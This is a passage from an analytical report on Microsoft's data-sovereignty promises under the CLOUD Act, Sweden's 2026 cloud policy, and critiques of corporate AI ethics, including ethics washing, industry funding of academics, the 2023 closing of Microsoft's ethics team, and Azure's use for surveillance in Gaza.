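Akenine was discussing these problems before the CLOUD Act existed. In *Molnet*, a set of slides from about 2015, he listed questions that customers ask, including "Where is my data?" and whether they may audit Microsoft's data centres. His short answer was "promise" and "prove", which meant following security standards, letting auditors check, and showing the results. He also told customers that although the data centres were in the EU, access and transfers could take place outside it. One slide has the heading "Disclosure of data to authorities", but no record survives of what he said about it.

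The idea of promising and proving fits his later demand for clear responsibility. It works well for security, where an auditor can check who has a key to the server room, but an auditor can't certify what an American court will order next year.

By 2023 Akenine was speaking about sovereignty, meaning control over one's own data and digital services. Swetugg's *Azure Sweden and Microsoft cloud for sovereignty* (2023) lists him and Asbjörn Ejsing, who led Microsoft's data centres in Sweden, as speakers at a developer conference in Stockholm. The questions in the abstract are whether society is ready for new threats to data centres, what digital sovereignty is, and what Microsoft Cloud for Sovereignty is. The abstract pairs a public problem with a product from the speakers' employer. Without a transcript, it is unclear whether Akenine explained the product's legal limits.

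### What Microsoft promises, and what it cannot

In June 2025, the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without explicit authorisation. Carniaux, who was under oath, replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that," according to it-daily's *Legal Director confirmed*. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits it would have to let Trump spy on EU data* reports that Microsoft would resist unfounded demands but is bound by the CLOUD Act.

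Two German experts read the answer differently in heise online's *Microsoft's sovereignty debacle*. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law, thought it showed that Microsoft had built its security promises "on sand". Stefan Hessel, a lawyer who advises companies, saw no need to panic. He argued that a European subsidiary must follow EU data protection law and may give personal data to a foreign authority only through official legal assistance between states. That leaves open what happens if an American court orders the parent company to produce data that the parent can reach itself.

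Much therefore depends on technical control. In *Microsoft opens sustainable data centre region in Sweden*, Yates-Roberts describes Microsoft's offer to store and process data within the EU. Computing's *Microsoft has announced new 'sovereign cloud' services* covers later additions, including encryption keys that customers keep themselves. The table lists the main safeguards alongside the problems that remain.

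| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and processing in the EU | Keeps data closer to European supervision | The CLOUD Act applies wherever the data is |
| Only staff living in Europe control remote access | Limits who can enter the systems | Their employer's parent company is still under US law |
| Keys held by the customer | Microsoft cannot read the stored data alone | Many services need readable data while they work |
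| A promise to contest demands | Makes the authority defend its demand | Applies only where there are legal grounds, and Microsoft may lose |

Microsoft's answer to the third problem is confidential computing, a technique meant to protect data even during processing. This improves on its 2021 response, which described encryption only for stored data and data in transit. An authority would still have to check that the AI service it wants works with confidential computing.

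Microsoft also stresses that the issue rarely arises. Disclosures of foreign companies' content to US law enforcement correspond to 0.008% of all the demands the company receives, and none involved a public sector customer. That is reassuring about the past, but the figure covers only law enforcement, and American intelligence agencies have separate powers under a surveillance law, FISA 702. It also doesn't show how a future US government would behave.

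Encryption also doesn't help if a supplier cuts off the service, a risk that Benjamin Schilz, head of the European software firm Wire, raised in Computing. Schilz sells a competing product, but his point holds because an authority that has the only key to its files still can't work if it can't open the program.

### Sweden's policy since May 2026

The government has taken a middle position. In *A cloud policy for Sweden* (2026), the Swedish Ministry of Finance acknowledges that some countries can make companies disclose data stored elsewhere, and that Europe depends heavily on suppliers from outside the EU. Authorities may continue to use those suppliers, but each must assess its own risks and is responsible for its choice.

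The government treats sovereignty as a spectrum. Highly sensitive information and critical services need a high degree of control, while ordinary tasks need less. Its definition covers the power to read data and also the power to deny access, a risk that encryption does not address. The government advises authorities to write exit clauses into contracts and to build applications that they can move to another supplier.

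Current law and policy offer support to both sides of the old dispute. Swedish law now lets authorities give confidential information to an outside company for technical processing or storage, which removes part of the obstacle Microsoft complained about in 2021. An EU decision from 2023 also permits transfers of personal data to American organisations that have joined a privacy framework. But the government wants to buy more from Swedish and European suppliers, and it has asked the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency to set up a shared AI platform for the public sector. Practice is mixed, as the Tax Agency also decided in November 2023 to investigate adopting Microsoft 365 and Teams (Skatteverket, 2024).

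Pressure for a firmer line continues. In *Sverige måste minska beroendet av big tech* (2026), a letter to the minister Erik Slottner, the consumer organisation Sveriges Konsumenter warned that relying on a few global companies makes people and the country vulnerable. The European Commission has since proposed a regulation on cloud and AI development. In July, the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Remittering av Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning* (2026) invited authorities, municipalities and companies, including Amazon's cloud business, to comment on the proposal.

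## What critics of corporate AI ethics say, and the replies

Critics of corporate AI ethics question how far to trust companies' promises to build and sell AI responsibly, a question Swedish authorities also face about suppliers' promises on data. They criticize technology companies in general, including Microsoft, but no published criticism of Akenine himself on this subject is known. Their best-known charge is ethics washing, which means using ethical language to look responsible or to avoid binding rules. The charge rests on claims about vague principles, delayed laws and company money, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

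### Principles without enforcement

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares them with the principles of medical ethics, which they closely resemble. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks the resemblance is misleading because AI developers lack the help that doctors have in applying their principles.

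His argument has four steps:

1. Reasonable people understand words such as "fairness" and "dignity" differently, and each reading requires something different in practice. A bank that wants equal approval rates, for example, may have to accept unequal error rates.
2. Someone must therefore choose a reading for each product. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have norms that their profession revised after failures and crimes. AI developers have no patient whose interests come first, and their employers' main legal duties are to shareholders.
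3. Doctors who choose badly can face a lawsuit or lose their licence. A software engineers' association can only expel a member, who can carry on working.
4. Principles alone therefore cannot guarantee ethical AI, although signing up to them costs a company nothing and can improve its reputation.

The best reply is that a company can make its principles specific. Microsoft does this with the Responsible AI Standard and its reviews of sensitive uses. By autumn 2023 it had completed roughly 600 of these reviews, almost 150 of them in the previous 11 months, and the total has since more than tripled. Each review produces guidance for a particular system. This resembles Mittelstadt's own recommendation to study real products case by case and build up precedents. He also cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found that having a code made no discernible difference to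 unethical behaviour unless the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it.

This reply answers the charge of vagueness well but is weaker on enforcement. A medical board can discipline a doctor against the hospital's wishes, whereas Microsoft's reviewers work for the company whose products they assess. Their precedents also help other developers only if Microsoft publishes them, and the company describes only a few cases in detail. The AI Act's high-risk duties will add some outside enforcement, but not until December 2027.

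### Voluntary ethics and the delay of law

*Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), by Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology and human rights, makes the best-known case that ethics can replace law. Politicians have limited time and expertise, so they are tempted to leave a problem alone if the industry seems to be dealing with it. A company that writes its own commitments can pick those it finds convenient and drop them when they become expensive. In the meantime, it keeps selling under the old rules. If this is true, voluntary ethics delays law even when the employees who work on it are sincere.

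Wagner proposed tests for voluntary ethics rather than rejecting it outright. They include participation by outsiders, independent oversight, openness about how decisions are made, and a stable set of standards. Microsoft does fairly well on some of these, because it has kept the same six principles since 2018 and pays or invites outside organisations to test its systems. It does worst on independent oversight, because no outsider is known to have the power to overrule its Responsible AI Council.

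The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of a few ethicists on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in 2019. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article in Der Tagesspiegel that April, he wrote that he had helped draft "red lines" for uses Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Other members objected, and the final text no longer called anything non-negotiable. Metzinger dismissed "trustworthy AI" as a marketing story invented by industry, but he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

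Later events partly contradict the theory of delay. The Commission proposed the AI Act only two years after the guidelines, and the Act bans social scoring. The guidelines did not prevent a law and may even have helped bring one about. But the Act exempts military systems, so it has no equivalent of Metzinger's red line on weapons.

Microsoft replies that it has asked for regulation. In a 2023 foreword to a policy paper for Japan, its president, Brad Smith, wrote, "No company is above the law," and argued that people who design and operate AI cannot be accountable unless the law governs their decisions. This goes further than many defences of self-regulation. The company's proposals included mandatory "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, a legal framework with separate rules for different layers of the technology, and access to AI for academic researchers. On 13 October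 2026 Smith again urged governments and industry to act, according to Digital Journal's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026).

How much this proves depends on what Microsoft does once a legislature starts drafting a law. The company called for a law on facial recognition in 2018, and its home state of Washington passed one in 2020, sponsored by a state senator who also worked for Microsoft. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the law because it wanted a moratorium.

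The negotiations on the AI Act followed a similar pattern. Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put a general-purpose model to a high-risk use, not on those that supply it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, described these efforts in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023). Microsoft's position has a serious argument behind it, since a supplier cannot foresee everything its customers will do. But the proposal would have moved costs from a few very large suppliers to thousands of customers, including Swedish municipalities. Legislators eventually gave model suppliers duties of their own. In 2025 Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to meet those duties, which Meta refused to sign.

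The accusation that Microsoft uses ethics to keep all law away is therefore wrong. There is better evidence that it supports regulation in general but lobbies for versions that place fewer duties on it. This is ordinary lobbying and is not improper. But a company's public call for regulation is weak evidence of which rules it would accept.

### The agreement with the Council of Europe

In early October 2026 Microsoft signed an agreement in Strasbourg with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. According to the Council of Europe (2026), the agreement is meant to establish "a framework for cooperation" that promotes human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Daws (2026), in *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*, reports that it also covers responsible technological development. These are aims, and no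 specific obligation, deadline or penalty for Microsoft is known, so the agreement cannot be counted as a binding commitment.

It also has a precedent. On 8 November 2017 the Council of Europe exchanged letters with eight technology firms and six associations, according to its *Digital Partnership*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms and also signed, names Microsoft among the participants. The cooperation was to begin with cybercrime, the protection of personal data, digital literacy and hate speech. Among other advantages, the Council of Europe offered companies help in running their social responsibility initiatives "more effectively". Such help may be useful, but a critic of ethics washing would point out that it also improves the companies' image.

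The Council of Europe does have a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The organisation says Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, a month after the EU ratified the treaty. The convention binds states and the EU. Microsoft cannot join it and has to follow its rules only where a government turns them into law.

### Company money in the debate

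In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for research on smoking and health for decades. They observe that many academics who study AI ethics receive money from these companies. They argue that people who depend on a funder tend to choose questions and answers the funder will accept, even if nobody intends this. Governments ask the same academics for advice, so companies can influence policy through people who appear independent.

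The researchers examined every tenure-track research professor in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched CVs and personal websites for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Microsoft. They also looked for any financial tie, such as a doctoral fellowship or an internship many years earlier. The percentages below exclude professors whose funding they could not determine.

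| Group | Direct funding from the companies | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Professors working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Professors with at least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The most quoted figure, 97%, covers only 33 people and counts an old internship the same as a large grant. The figure for direct funding is more informative but also uncertain, because another 16 professors who had written on AI ethics disclosed too little to classify. Depending on how many of them received direct funding, the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

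Professors who wrote about ethics were also no more likely to receive direct funding than AI professors in general. So the figures show that company money is common throughout the field, but not that companies single out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the companies' general interest in AI may explain much of the pattern, that they cannot prove any intention to influence academia, and that four elite universities do not represent all the others.

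Outside the universities, they found that 10 of 17 opinion articles on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a financial link to the companies. Microsoft sponsored FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, in two of its first three years. These findings show that the links exist, but the evidence that they change the research is weaker. It comes mostly from other industries and from individual cases, such as leaked instructions telling Google's researchers to "strike a positive tone".

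Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, warned against taking such criticism too far in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Companies can misuse ethical language, but that does not make ethical reasoning worthless or everyone who does it within a company a fraud. Critics who call a product unjust are themselves making an ethical argument, and legislators need such arguments to decide what to prohibit. Bietti's argument is a defence of ethical reasoning in general and does not provide a reason to trust a particular company's conclusions.

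Expertise inside companies also has practical value. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when she and Buolamwini published an audit of face analysis that embarrassed Microsoft. But company researchers' freedom to publish critical work has limits. Gebru later moved to Google and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a critical paper on language models. She says Google fired her, while the company says it accepted her resignation.

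Outsiders often cannot study a system unless its owner allows it. Abdalla and Abdalla accept this and want legislation that would force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. They also consider disclosure insufficient because it reveals a conflict of interest without removing it. By that standard, Akenine's openness about his employer is necessary but does not settle how much an audience should rely on him.

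### The team Microsoft closed in 2023

In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced it to about seven. Microsoft replied that it had spent six years increasing the number of people responsible for its principles, in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which remained open.

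Microsoft's staffing figures support that answer. Later that year the company counted nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI, so the last seven members would have been about 2% of that workforce. But only just over a third of the 350 worked on it full time, according to figures that Natasha Crampton, head of the Office, gave in May.

The team's function matters more than its size. Former members told Platformer that product developers often read the Office's principles but did not know how to apply them, and that the team's job was to show them how. Mittelstadt considers this step from principle to practice the hardest. The team had also warned in a memo that Microsoft's image generator could hurt artists by imitating their styles, and staff had suggested blocking the names of living artists in prompts. Employees said the company began testing the product publicly without that block.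 Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo's concerns.

Platformer also obtained a recording of the meeting about the 2022 reorganisation, in which a Microsoft vice president told the team that Kevin Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Scott also co-leads the Responsible AI Council. One of the people who set the pace therefore also oversaw the checks that could slow it down, though this does not prove that he neglected safety.

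### Surveillance on Microsoft's cloud

A more serious failure became public in 2025. That May, Microsoft said that its own review, with help from an outside firm, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft ordered a new review by an outside law firm. On 25 September Smith announced that the review had found evidence for parts of the report, including the Israeli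 defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions, citing its rule against using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft's own rules class a use as sensitive if it restricts human rights, but the company's controls did not stop this one. Smith said Microsoft does not look at its customers' content, and he credited the Guardian with information the company could not have obtained itself. The reporting achieved in seven weeks what the earlier review had not, but its effect was limited. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and Microsoft continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

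The case also shows a difficulty with Swedish customers holding their own encryption keys. The keys help protect data from American demands, but they also make it harder for Microsoft to notice when a customer misuses its services. Reviews before a sale and reports from whistleblowers and journalists then become more important.

### Swedish proposals for outside scrutiny

The Institute for Futures Studies (Institutet för framtidsstudier) in Stockholm wants to give outsiders formal powers to examine AI. Its undated policy brief, *AI och samhällspåverkan* ("AI and its effects on society"), deals mainly with recommendation systems on large platforms and does not name Microsoft. The brief's central idea is "infusion", in which companies use ordinary updates to add AI to services people already use, so users never actively choose to adopt it. The description also fits Copilot, which Microsoft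 has added to office programs that many Swedish workplaces had used for years.

The brief finds gaps in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms do not have to hand over data that they regard as trade secrets or say they do not have, and the law has no mechanism for examining long-term effects on society. Institutet för framtidsstudier wants companies to have to apply for permission to keep information confidential instead. It also proposes an independent ethical review before a company adds AI to an existing service, and a duty to report major changes to authorities and users.

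Such a review would answer the objection that Microsoft's reviewers work for Microsoft, although the brief doesn't specify who would appoint and pay the new reviewers. The review probably wouldn't have uncovered the Israeli case, in which a single customer used ordinary cloud storage for a harmful purpose. Besides compulsion, the institute suggests tax relief and certification for companies that behave well. Certification could itself become ethics washing if the requirements were weak.

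Per Axbom, a Swedish writer and lecturer on digital ethics, focuses on how people avoid responsibility. In *AI och Människor* ("AI and humans"), he calls blaming a machine for what people have done *ansvarsprojektion*, or "responsibility projection". In his caricature, a company says that the machine "hallucinated" and that the company is responsible only when the result is good.

Axbom's model from October 2023 maps more than fifteen groups that influence AI or are affected by it. Beyond the developers and users in Akenine's phrase, Axbom includes owners, financiers, purchasers, the workers who label data, supervisory authorities and "the forgotten", who have no voice. He asks who owns the systems, who builds them, who gets to decide about them, and who gains or loses. These questions draw attention to the business decisions that Mittelstadt says most ethics codes do not address. But like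 Akenine's phrase, the map does not establish who must correct a particular mistake.
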